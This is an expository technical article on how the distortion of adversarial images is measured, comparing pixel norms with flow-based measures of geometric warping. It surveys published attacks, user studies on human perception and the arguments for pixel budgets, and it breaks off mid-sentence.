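# Flow-Based and Other Geometric Distortion Measures for Adversarial Images

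## Adversarial images, pixel norms and flow fields

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label, although a person still sees the same thing. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that barely visible changes to a photograph could make a neural network give almost any answer. In one set, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Researchers have since built attacks that find such images and defences meant to resist them. Both need a distortion measure to quantify how far the altered image is from the original.

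Most work computes that number from pixel values: subtract one image from the other and summarise the differences. A geometric measure treats the altered image as the original with its pixels moved, like a print on a rubber sheet that someone has pulled slightly out of shape, and records how far and how unevenly they have moved. The two approaches can disagree badly, since sliding a detailed picture sideways by one pixel changes a great many pixel values and almost nothing that a viewer would notice. A flow field lists the displacement of every pixel, and flow-based measures start from that list. ("Flow" here means pixel displacement, not the normalizing flows or flow matching of generative modelling.)

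### What makes an image adversarial

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the definition as three conditions that must hold together. Take a classifier $F$, an image $x$ of class $c_x$, an altered image $\hat{x}$, a distance $D$ and a number $\varepsilon$. Then $\hat{x}$ is adversarial if

$$F(x)=c_x \;\wedge\; F(\hat{x})\neq c_x \;\wedge\; D(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon .$$

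A classifier labels the original image correctly but gives the adversarial image a different label, and the distance $D$ between the two images is at most the budget $\varepsilon$. The distance $D$ is called the threat metric when it determines which altered images a classifier should withstand.

Requiring that the classifier label the original image correctly affects the results of a test. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, an attacker who may pick the easiest wrong label doesn't need to change 20% of the images. A tester who includes those images in the test counts ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

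Most of the difficulty is in choosing the distance $D$, because a single choice usually has to serve three different purposes.

One use of a distance measure is to limit the search for an adversarial image. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a classifier assign a given image to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. Other attacks set a maximum distance beforehand and search within it for the image most damaging to the classifier. Any distance that an optimiser can handle works for this purpose.

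The distance also defines what a defence must withstand. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) assign each image a set $S$ of allowed alterations and call this choice the attack model. A claim of robustness then covers only the alterations in $S$, and failing on an alteration just outside $S$ does not contradict it.

Finally, using a distance budget assumes that any image within it still looks the same to people. Neither the search nor the defence establishes this. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one. Mądry and colleagues want $S$ to capture perceptual similarity, but they limit each pixel's change and leave fuller notions of similarity to later research.

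One remedy is to stop using the distance to judge whether two images belong to the same class. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example by requiring that a person give both images the same class and, separately, that the distance between them be small. This definition is cleaner in theory. But in one of their own examples, where a network reads a red traffic light as green, they approximate the human judge by treating two images at a very small pixel distance as the same, so they again use the distance in place of human judgment.

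### The three pixel norms

A greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels is a list of $hw$ brightness values, and a colour image is a list of $3hw$, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue. Scale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write $n$ for the length of the list. The usual distances are then

$$L_0 = \#\{i : x_i \neq \hat{x}_i\},\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2},\qquad L_\infty=\max_i |x_i-\hat{x}_i| .$$

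$L_0$ counts the values that changed, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L_\infty$ is the largest single change. Suppose that an attacker raises one value by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone. Then $L_0$ is 2, $L_2$ is 0.5 and $L_\infty$ is 0.4. If the attacker instead nudges all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.01, $L_0$ jumps to its maximum, $L_2$ comes to about 0.55, and $L_\infty$ is only 0.01. So an alteration can be tiny under one norm and as large as possible under another. ($L_0$ is not strictly a norm, because doubling every difference leaves the count where it was.)

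Published distortion figures are not always comparable, even when the measure has the same name. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three channels changed, whereas Sharif and colleagues count each channel separately, so their maximum for a 32-by-32 image is 3,072 rather than 1,024. Szegedy and colleagues search with $L_2$ but report a root-mean-square distortion, which divides by $n$, the number of pixel values, before taking the square root. For the 784-pixel handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, the $L_2$ distance is 28 times the root-mean-square distortion, so their average distortion of 0.058 for one small network is an $L_2$ distance of about 1.6. Readers also have to check whether pixel values run to 1 or to 255.

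For $L_\infty$ there is at least an argument for a particular budget. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note that digital images often store 8 bits per value and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so there is no good reason for a classifier to react to smaller changes. This argument supports only very small budgets. For MNIST the same paper uses 0.25, more than sixty times 1/255, on the grounds that nearly all of the pixels are either ink or blank and people can easily read the altered digits. That reasoning is specific to MNIST and does not carry over to photographs.

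### Attacks that follow the gradient

A neural classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss, which measures the classifier's error on the true label. The gradient shows how much the loss would change if each pixel value increased slightly.

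The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step along that gradient,

$$\hat{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y$ the true label. Every pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever hurts more. The method works because the small pushes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, they shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the size of the image, while the $L_\infty$ distance stays at $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back to the nearest point of the allowed set if it has strayed outside.

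Carlini and Wagner's attack, usually written C&W, has no fixed budget. It minimises a weighted sum,

$$D(x,\hat{x})+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(\hat{x})_i - Z(\hat{x})_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

in which $Z$ are the logits, $t$ is the target class and $\kappa$ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. The term after $c$ is an adversarial loss: it falls as the target's logit catches up with its strongest rival. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $c$ that still yields a misclassified image, so that the optimiser goes on reducing the distance and does not spend all its effort on the label.

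Adversarial training turns an attack into a defence. At each training step the developer runs the attack on the current batch of images and fits the classifier to the altered versions under their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ are the network's parameters. It helps a good deal against the attack in question. Goodfellow and colleagues brought one MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images down from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, and 46% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, against the strongest attacks in their tests. But $S$ appears inside the formula. The network practises on pixel changes within an $L_\infty$ limit, and the training objective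 contains nothing about images in which the pixels have moved.

### Lighting, material and geometry

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) notes that computer vision separates two aspects of how an object looks in an image. Lighting and material determine how bright a point is, and geometry determines where it lands in the image. FGSM, PGD and C&W all make small changes to brightness and leave every point of the scene where it was. A small turn of the camera moves the points but leaves their brightness largely unchanged.

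Any displacement can be written as a change in pixel values, but the change tends to be large. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that views of one object from different angles can be relatively far apart in pixel space. An attack limited to small pixel differences never reaches such images, so a test built on it leaves them out.

Xiao and colleagues built an attack, stAdv, that searches over pixel displacements and leaves the brightness values alone. They adapted the technique from image synthesis. In *View Synthesis by Appearance Flow*, Zhou, Tulsiani and colleagues (2016) generated pictures of objects such as cars and chairs from new angles. Their network predicted where in the input photograph to copy each new pixel's colour from, instead of inventing the colour. Because the colours are copied, the object keeps them, and fine texture survives better. This suits an attacker who wants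 the altered image to still look like the same photograph.

### Flow fields and backward sampling

A flow field $f$ assigns to each pixel $i$ of the altered image a displacement vector $f_i=(\Delta u_i,\Delta v_i)$, horizontal and vertical. If the pixel sits at $(\hat{u}_i,\hat{v}_i)$, it takes its value from the original image at

$$(u_i,v_i)=(\hat{u}_i+\Delta u_i,\;\hat{v}_i+\Delta v_i).$$

The vector points from the new image back to the old one, so if every vector is $(1,0)$, each pixel copies its right-hand neighbour and the picture moves one pixel to the left.

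Moving each original pixel forward to its new position might put two pixels in the same spot and leave other spots empty. *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) gives this as its reason for mapping backwards, from output to input. The value of every output pixel is looked up in the input, so none is left empty.

The lookup location is rarely a whole number. At column 10.3 and row 19.4 there is no pixel, only four around it, and bilinear interpolation blends them according to how near they are:

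$$\hat{x}_i=\sum_{q\in N(u_i,v_i)} x_q\,\big(1-|u_i-u_q|\big)\big(1-|v_i-v_q|\big).$$

Here $N(u_i,v_i)$ is the set of four pixels around the lookup location, and $x_q$ is the value of pixel $q$ in the original. Doing this for every pixel produces the warp. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) brought this sampler into neural networks. Zhou and colleagues wrote it in the four-neighbour form, which stAdv uses unchanged. *STBA* (2024), an attack for when the attacker can only query the classifier, also uses that form unchanged, but it warps only the high-frequency part of the image, roughly its fine detail.

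For example, if the output pixel at column 10, row 20 (counting rows downwards) has the flow vector $(0.3,-0.6)$, its brightness is sampled from column 10.3, row 19.4 of the input image. The sum below uses made-up brightness values for the four neighbouring pixels.

| Neighbour (column, row) | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 19) | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.042 |
| (11, 19) | 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.162 |
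| (10, 20) | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.056 |
| (11, 20) | 1.0 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.120 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.380 |

The pixel has moved by $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.6^2}\approx 0.67$ of a pixel, and its value has risen from 0.2 to 0.38. That is a change of 0.18, or about 46 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The change is this large only because the pixel lies beside a sharp vertical edge. In a patch of even colour, all four neighbours have the same value, so a displacement that stays inside the patch leaves the pixel's value unchanged.

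The weights are never negative and sum to one, so the new value always falls between the darkest and the brightest of the four neighbours. A warp therefore keeps pixel values within the legal range, whereas Carlini and Wagner had to compare several methods for keeping their edits inside it. However, warping by a fraction of a pixel also blurs the image slightly, and a viewer may notice the blur and not the movement. For example, shifting a one-pixel checkerboard sideways by half a pixel turns every interior pixel the same grey.

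### Why an attack can search over flows

For a gradient attack to work on displacements, a small change in a flow vector has to produce a small, computable change in the classifier's loss. Bilinear interpolation provides this. Between whole-number columns the output value is a straight-line function of $\Delta u$, and its slope is the right-hand neighbours minus the left-hand ones, weighted by row. In the example that is $0.6\,(0.9-0.1)+0.4\,(1.0-0.2)=0.80$. Increase $\Delta u$ from 0.30 to 0.31 and the pixel's value rises from 0.380 to 0.388. The chain rule does the rest:

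$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta u_i}=\sum_{c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}_i^{\,c}}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i^{\,c}}{\partial u_i},$$

with $c$ running over the colour channels. The left factor is the same pixel gradient that FGSM uses, and the right factor is the slope just computed. All three channels share one flow vector, so the attacker of a 32-by-32 colour image has 2,048 numbers to adjust instead of 3,072, and cannot tint a pixel by moving its red channel alone.

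*Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) formulates the search in the same way as a pixel attack, maximising the classification loss over all flow fields in an allowed set. Pixel values still change, but only because of the displacement. stAdv has no allowed set and instead adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring flow vectors.

The slope changes abruptly at whole-number locations, where one set of four neighbours replaces another. Jaderberg and colleagues handle this with sub-gradients, which in effect means choosing the slope from one side of the break. This matters here because an unaltered image has zero flow everywhere, so a search that starts from the original starts with every pixel on a break. Taken literally, their published slope formula returns the pixel's own brightness at such a point instead of a difference between neighbours, so anyone who codes a warp by hand should compute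 the difference explicitly.

Another weakness is that the slope depends on only four pixels, so it carries no information about an edge three pixels away. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) describes bilinear sampling as the de facto standard and its gradients as poor, and replaces them with gradients estimated from several sample points. The paper is about networks that learn to transform images, but flow-based attacks use the same sampler. When such an attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have stalled on a flat patch.

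## Checking what a pixel distance says about two images

A tester who limits an attack to $D(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon$ usually hopes that the limit picks out the images that still look like the original. Sharif and colleagues split this hope into two claims, either of which can fail without the other:

$$\text{necessity:}\quad \hat{x}\text{ looks like }x\;\Rightarrow\;D(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon$$

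$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad D(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\hat{x}\text{ looks like }x$$

If a small pixel distance is not necessary for two images to look alike, some images that look unchanged lie outside the distance budget, and neither the attack nor adversarial training reaches them. If a small distance is not sufficient, the budget includes images that people would also label differently from the original. An attack that returns one of these has not exposed a fault in the classifier, and training on it teaches the classifier to give the original label to an image that now shows something else.

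"Looks like" can mean that people give both images the same label, or that they cannot tell them apart. The second test is much stricter, since a visible scratch across a photograph of a cat changes the image but not its label. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) argues that the stricter test is wrong for most uses. When a system processes millions of images automatically, nobody inspects them, so an attacker has little reason to hide the change. Borji would call an image adversarial whenever the classifier gets it wrong and the correct label has not changed, however visible the alteration.

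### A shifted edge

In this example, a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has a black left half (0) and a white right half (1). Shifting the image one pixel to the left and filling the right border with white changes only one column of 32 pixels, from black to white. For comparison, a second distortion leaves the edge in place and changes every pixel by 8/255, upwards in the black half and downwards in the white half. The table adds a much smaller shift and a second image made of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide.

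| Picture and alteration | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, moved by one pixel | 32 | 5.66 | 1 |
| Edge, every pixel changed by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| Edge, moved by 0.031 of a pixel | 32 | 0.18 | 0.031 |
| Stripes, moved by one pixel | 1,024 | 32 | 1 |

Under $L_2$, the shifted image is more than five times as far from the original as the image with every pixel changed, and under $L_\infty$ it is about 32 times as far. Under $L_0$, the image with every pixel changed is farther. None of these distances reflects that the shifted image still shows the same edge, one pixel over.

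The stripes are a worse case than the plain edge, because moving them by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The resulting $L_2$ distance is 32, the largest possible between two grey images of this size. Enlarging the budget to admit small shifts therefore doesn't work, since a budget that admits this shift admits every 32-by-32 grey image. Under $L_\infty$, the plain edge already shows the same problem, because shifting it produces the maximum distance of 1. Giving each image its own threshold, which Sharif and colleagues consider, doesn't help either, because the stripes would still need a threshold of 32.

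Real photographs lie between the edge and the stripes. Sharif and colleagues compared two 32-by-32 colour photographs with versions that earlier researchers had slightly rotated and shifted, which made a network mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. Each pair looks alike to a person, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the $L_2$ distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the $L_\infty$ distance was at least 0.87 out of 1.

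Anyone can run this check on their own test set by shifting each image by one pixel, computing its distance from the original, and comparing that distance with the budget. For images where the distance exceeds the budget, a robustness score under that budget provides no evidence about one-pixel shifts. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a single sharp black-to-white edge is enough to make the distance too large, because the edge can move only 0.031 of a pixel before the distance reaches the budget.

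### Images within the budget that people misread

Shifts and rotations show that a small pixel distance is not necessary for two images to look alike. Testing whether it is sufficient requires human judgments, so Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 images by choosing from ten categories. Some saw unaltered images, others saw adversarial images meant to look the same as the originals, and the rest saw images at a similar distance that the researchers had designed to mislead both people and the classifier. No participant saw two versions of the same image. If separate groups label an image and its altered copy differently, the two certainly do not look alike.

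For the $L_0$ study, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible while watching the classifier's output. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, about 35 of 784. A standard automatic attack, which made the images meant to look unchanged, changed 4.90%. For each of the other norms, the team used an optimiser to alter 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. They set it to aim for a high structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, in the images meant to look the same, and a low SSIM in those meant to mislead.

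| Norm and distance | Unaltered | Altered to look the same | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, 4–5% of pixels (201 people) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$ = 6 (99 people) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$ = 0.1 (99 people) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy. The $L_0$ result is the starkest because changing about 35 pixels was enough to make people confidently read a different digit. The 79% in the last row is also a significant drop from 91%. At an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1, even the images meant to look unchanged were harder to read correctly.

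These studies show that misleading images exist inside the budget, but not that ordinary attacks produce them, as Sharif and colleagues acknowledge. They also concede that a lower threshold might be sufficient, which matters because their thresholds are high by current standards. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced the leaderboard that most researchers use to compare defences, and its CIFAR-10 budget is an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, less than a third of their 0.1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives an $L_2$ distance of only 1.74, so their $L_2$ threshold of 6 is more than three times the largest $L_2$ distance possible within the leaderboard's $L_\infty$ budget. Budgets stated directly in $L_2$ can be smaller still. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which is about spotting defects in photographs of manufactured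 goods, uses 64/255, or about 0.25.

So the user studies leave open whether 8/255 is small enough. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept a then-record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench runs. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier had got wrong. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average, and each did at least 21% better on the unattacked versions.

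Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it its original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the raters agreed on the same wrong class, which suggests that the attack had in effect changed the image to show a different object. Removing the invalid images raises the classifier's score to 79.49%.

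All three people belonged to the research team, so the 7% is a rough figure. It also depends on the classifier. Changes that mean nothing to a person can fool a fragile network, but an attack on a robust one has to alter what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily. If this is right, sufficiency at a fixed budget declines as defences improve, and 8/255 could be a reasonable budget for testing a weak classifier but a poor budget for testing the best.

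*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes the same budget for a different reason, reporting that simple detection programs catch nearly all AutoAttack images at 8/255. This finding is relevant to whether such an attack would get past an automatic filter, but it is not evidence about human viewers.

### When people start to notice

Labelling small thumbnails is a coarse test, because people notice a change long before they relabel the picture. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) instead measured the just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest change a viewer can see. They had surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with a pixel norm, and that half of those 27 did so because other papers had.

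The study covers the whole family of norms

$$\|x-x_0\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-x_{0,i}|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

of which $L_2$ is the case $p=2$ and $L_\infty$ the limit as $p$ grows. If some $p$ matched perception, then for any given photograph $x_0$, all the just-noticeably different images would lie at the same $p$-distance from it. The threshold may differ from photograph to photograph, so the hypothesis is a generous one.

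Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, 299 pixels square, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen an alteration one step at a time. They could go back to the original, and they submitted the image as soon as it looked different. Each photograph had ten kinds of alteration, or directions. Eight raised dark values and lowered light ones by the same amount $a$. These eight differed in how many values they changed (1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203), whether they changed only the red channel, and where the changed pixels were. The other two followed the changes that FGSM and PGD make. Sen and colleagues used four extra trials, in which the photograph suddenly became very noisy, to identify people who were clicking without looking, and kept only 42 of the 68 participants.

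The design makes it possible to reject every $p$ without estimating any of them. When an alteration changes $s$ values by exactly $a$ each, its distance is

$$\|x-x_0\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}.$$

If an $L_p$ distance determined when people notice a change, they would notice changes along two directions with the same $s$ at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. On the cat, Sen and colleagues compared 288 red values scattered at random with 288 red values around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered ones at $a=62$ and the ones around the eyes at $a=37$, a difference too large to attribute to chance ($p$-value $9.5\times10^{-6}$). On the panda, the median fell from 57.5 to 31 when the researchers moved the 288 changes from separate pixels into all three channels of 96 pixels. $L_0$ needs a separate argument. It equals $s$ however large $a$ becomes, so it cannot explain why an invisible change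 becomes visible as $a$ grows.

In one case, people noticed an altered square in the middle of the panda at an average of 6.5 steps, but needed 9.9 when the alteration covered the whole picture. Every $L_p$ distance with finite $p$ predicts that they would notice the whole-picture alteration sooner. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's outline stood out against the black and white fur.

### How far off each measure is

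A measure that doesn't match perception exactly might still be useful as a rough approximation. Sen, Zhu and colleagues quantify the mismatch in the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*. For each measure, they find the distance at which people first notice a change in each of the ten directions, then divide the largest distance by the smallest. A measure that matched perception would score 1.

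| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| 2-norm ($L_2$) | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| $L_\infty$ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network embedding, 2-norm | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The 3-norm fits best on the macaw and the cat, and $L_\infty$ on the panda. The 2019 version, which compared the spread of the distances, also favoured the 3-norm. But the ranking depends heavily on a few directions. The panda's ratios for the 1-, 2- and 3-norm all come from a single comparison, between changing every value (noticed at 9.5 steps) and changing one value out of 268,203 (noticed at about 34.5). In about half of the trials with one altered value, the participant gave up without seeing anything, and the table leaves those trials out. This evidence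 is too weak to justify adopting the 3-norm. However, no measure's ratio came near 1, even with only ten directions, and more directions could only move the ratios further from 1.

Sen and colleagues found that the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8 steps out of 255 excludes some changes that people don't notice and allows some that they do. When they altered a patch of 8 by 12 pixels in the middle of the cat, the Inception V3 classifier switched to "lynx" at 20 steps, but people noticed nothing until 35. Changes from 20 up to 35 steps therefore fool the classifier unnoticed, but they exceed the budget. On the panda, people noticed the FGSM change at 4 steps, half the budget.

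Earth mover's distance is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another, like moving piles of soil. Sen and colleagues measure each move by the difference between two pixel values, regardless of where the pixels are. The shifted stripes have exactly as many black and white pixels as the original, so the distance between the two images is zero. The study did not include a version that measures distance across the picture, so the poor results for earth mover's distance are not evidence against measuring that kind of movement.

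SSIM multiplies three comparisons, which the study computed in small windows across the image:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x_0,x)=\frac{2\mu_{x_0}\mu_x+C_1}{\mu_{x_0}^2+\mu_x^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{x_0}\sigma_x+C_2}{\sigma_{x_0}^2+\sigma_x^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{x_0x}+C_3}{\sigma_{x_0}\sigma_x+C_3}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value in the window, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, $\sigma_{x_0x}$ the covariance between the two images, and the constants $C$ keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly blank. The factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern, and 1 is a perfect match. The pattern factor compares pixels at the same position, so SSIM has the same problem with shifts as pixel distances. In the striped picture the covariance turns negative and the score drops nearly to −1, its minimum. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly moved copy.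 Yet two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face swapped in.

The network embedding is the list of 2,048 numbers in Inception V3's last hidden layer. On the macaw, the median just-noticeable change had an embedding distance of 1.8 when it consisted of scattered red values and 13.6 when it followed PGD. Sen and colleagues had aimed PGD at that same network, and an attack works by changing the network's internal numbers, which makes the larger distance less surprising. The result is a reason not to measure an attack with the model under attack. It does not rule out learned distances such as LPIPS, which the study did not test.

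None of the ten directions moved pixels, and the instructions told participants that the changes would involve no rotation or cropping. The study is therefore strong evidence that pixel norms are a poor measure of changes in brightness and colour, but it doesn't show that a flow-based measure would do better. That depends on whether people notice warps, which other experiments have tested. Participants could also see the original and watched it change, so a viewer who sees only the altered image would probably tolerate larger changes.

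### The case for pixel norms

Researchers know most of this but still use pixel norms. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines an attack as a perturbation inside a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed pixel distance of the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, acknowledges that these norms model human perception imperfectly but defends them because they are mathematically explicit. This defence is fair, and parts of it are strong.

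Pixel norms are very easy to compute with. To bring an image back inside an $L_\infty$ budget, a program clips each value separately. The most damaging small step also has a formula. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, then among all changes $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ the largest first-order increase is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

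For $p=\infty$ the best step is FGSM's, and for $p=2$ it points along the gradient. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) extends this to an equation that the optimal attack satisfies for any $p$ of 2 or more. More complicated budgets can also be manageable. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limit both the sum of all changes and the largest single change, and still project exactly onto the allowed set by searching for one number. These results are a reason to search with a pixel norm, but they don't help decide which images a classifier ought to withstand.

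The same formula can prove that no change within the budget will flip a classifier's answer. If a linear classifier decides by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, a change within the budget can shift that score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, so the answer can't flip if the score is further than that from zero. Proofs for deep networks take much more work, but the simple shape of the set of allowed changes makes them easier. However, if the budget included one of the images in which Bartoldson's raters saw a new object, the proof would guarantee that the classifier gives the wrong answer on that image.

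The norms probably persist mainly because they let researchers compare results. Researchers used to test their defences with their own attacks, which were often weak. *RobustBench* replaced these with one attack suite, one budget and a shared collection of models. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), which proposes a different threat metric, still calls the norm-bounded setting a natural place to start, and observes that scores on the leaderboard have levelled off below 100%. Some of that gap may come from the benchmark itself. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right about the invalid images, a classifier that agreed with people on every attacked picture would score around 90%.

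Scores are comparable only under the same norm and the same budget. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* tests one defence at an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255 and an $L_2$ distance of 64/255, and finds the second attack weaker. The $L_2$ budget is the larger number, but it allows a much smaller change. Spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image, it changes each value by about 1.2/255, and by less on a larger image.

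Two attacks with the same norm and budget can still differ a great deal. Shirian and colleagues value norm budgets for making comparisons reproducible, but their study of the 1-norm shows how much a budget can leave open. The 1-norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a total of 4 could mean four values flipped from black to white, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changed by a third of a brightness step. When they capped the largest single change at 32/255 or less, across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success while the median peak change fell by 80%, a difference the 1-norm doesn't measure. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, respond to the same looseness by tuning $p$, and find that values from 1.3 to 1.5 best balance changes that touch few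 pixels against changes that vary smoothly. They judged this balance with formulas rather than viewers, which may be why their preferred $p$ is so far from the 3-norm.

If the budget is small enough, any two images within it must look the same, because 8-bit rounding removes very small changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. The experiments suggest that the safe budget is smaller than common practice assumes. A budget of 8/255 let in relabelled images on CIFAR-10, and viewers noticed one attack on the panda at 4/255. With a still smaller budget, a tester can be fairly confident that everything inside it looks the same, but each reduction also excludes more of the images that look the same but lie further away. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255, for example, the black-and-white edge can move by at most 0.004 of a pixel.

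## Measuring the size of a deformation

Shifting an image by one pixel can change its pixel values by as much as any sensible limit allows, so a tester who wants a classifier to withstand small shifts and rotations has to limit the flow field instead. For a 32-by-32 image, the flow field has 1,024 displacement vectors, which must be reduced to a single number to set a limit. Some measures calculate that number from how far the pixels move, others from how differently neighbouring pixels move. The choice matters because the same deformation can be the smallest of a set under one measure and the largest under another.

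In the formulas below, $f_p=(\Delta u_p,\Delta v_p)$ is the displacement of pixel $p$, measured in pixels, $N(p)$ is the set of pixels directly above, below, left and right of it, and $n$ is the number of pixels.

### Differences between neighbours

The stAdv attack of Xiao and colleagues keeps its warps smooth by penalising the flow loss,

$$L_{\text{flow}}(f)=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}.$$

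For every pixel, the formula subtracts each neighbour's displacement vector, takes the length of the difference and adds up the lengths. Each adjacent pair enters twice, once from either side, so a 32-by-32 grid gives 3,968 terms. (stAdv multiplies this sum by a weight and adds it to an adversarial loss.)

The flow loss is zero whenever all the vectors are equal, however long they are, so an image shifted by ten pixels has the same flow loss as an unaltered one.

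The flow loss also doesn't distinguish a gentle stretch from a cut. Suppose the left edge of a 32-by-32 image stays where it is and the right edge moves by one pixel. The displacement could grow evenly from column to column, which stretches the picture slightly, or the left half could stay still while the right half moves by one pixel, which removes a column from the middle. In both cases the differences along each row add up to 1, so both flows have a loss of 64. Total variation measures, including the flow loss, have this property because they add up the sizes of the steps without squaring them.

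Squaring the differences separates the two cases. Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFFS*, deform three-dimensional skull scans until a group of classifiers assigns them the other sex, as an aid to planning facial surgery. One of their two penalties is the average squared derivative of the displacement. For a flat image it is

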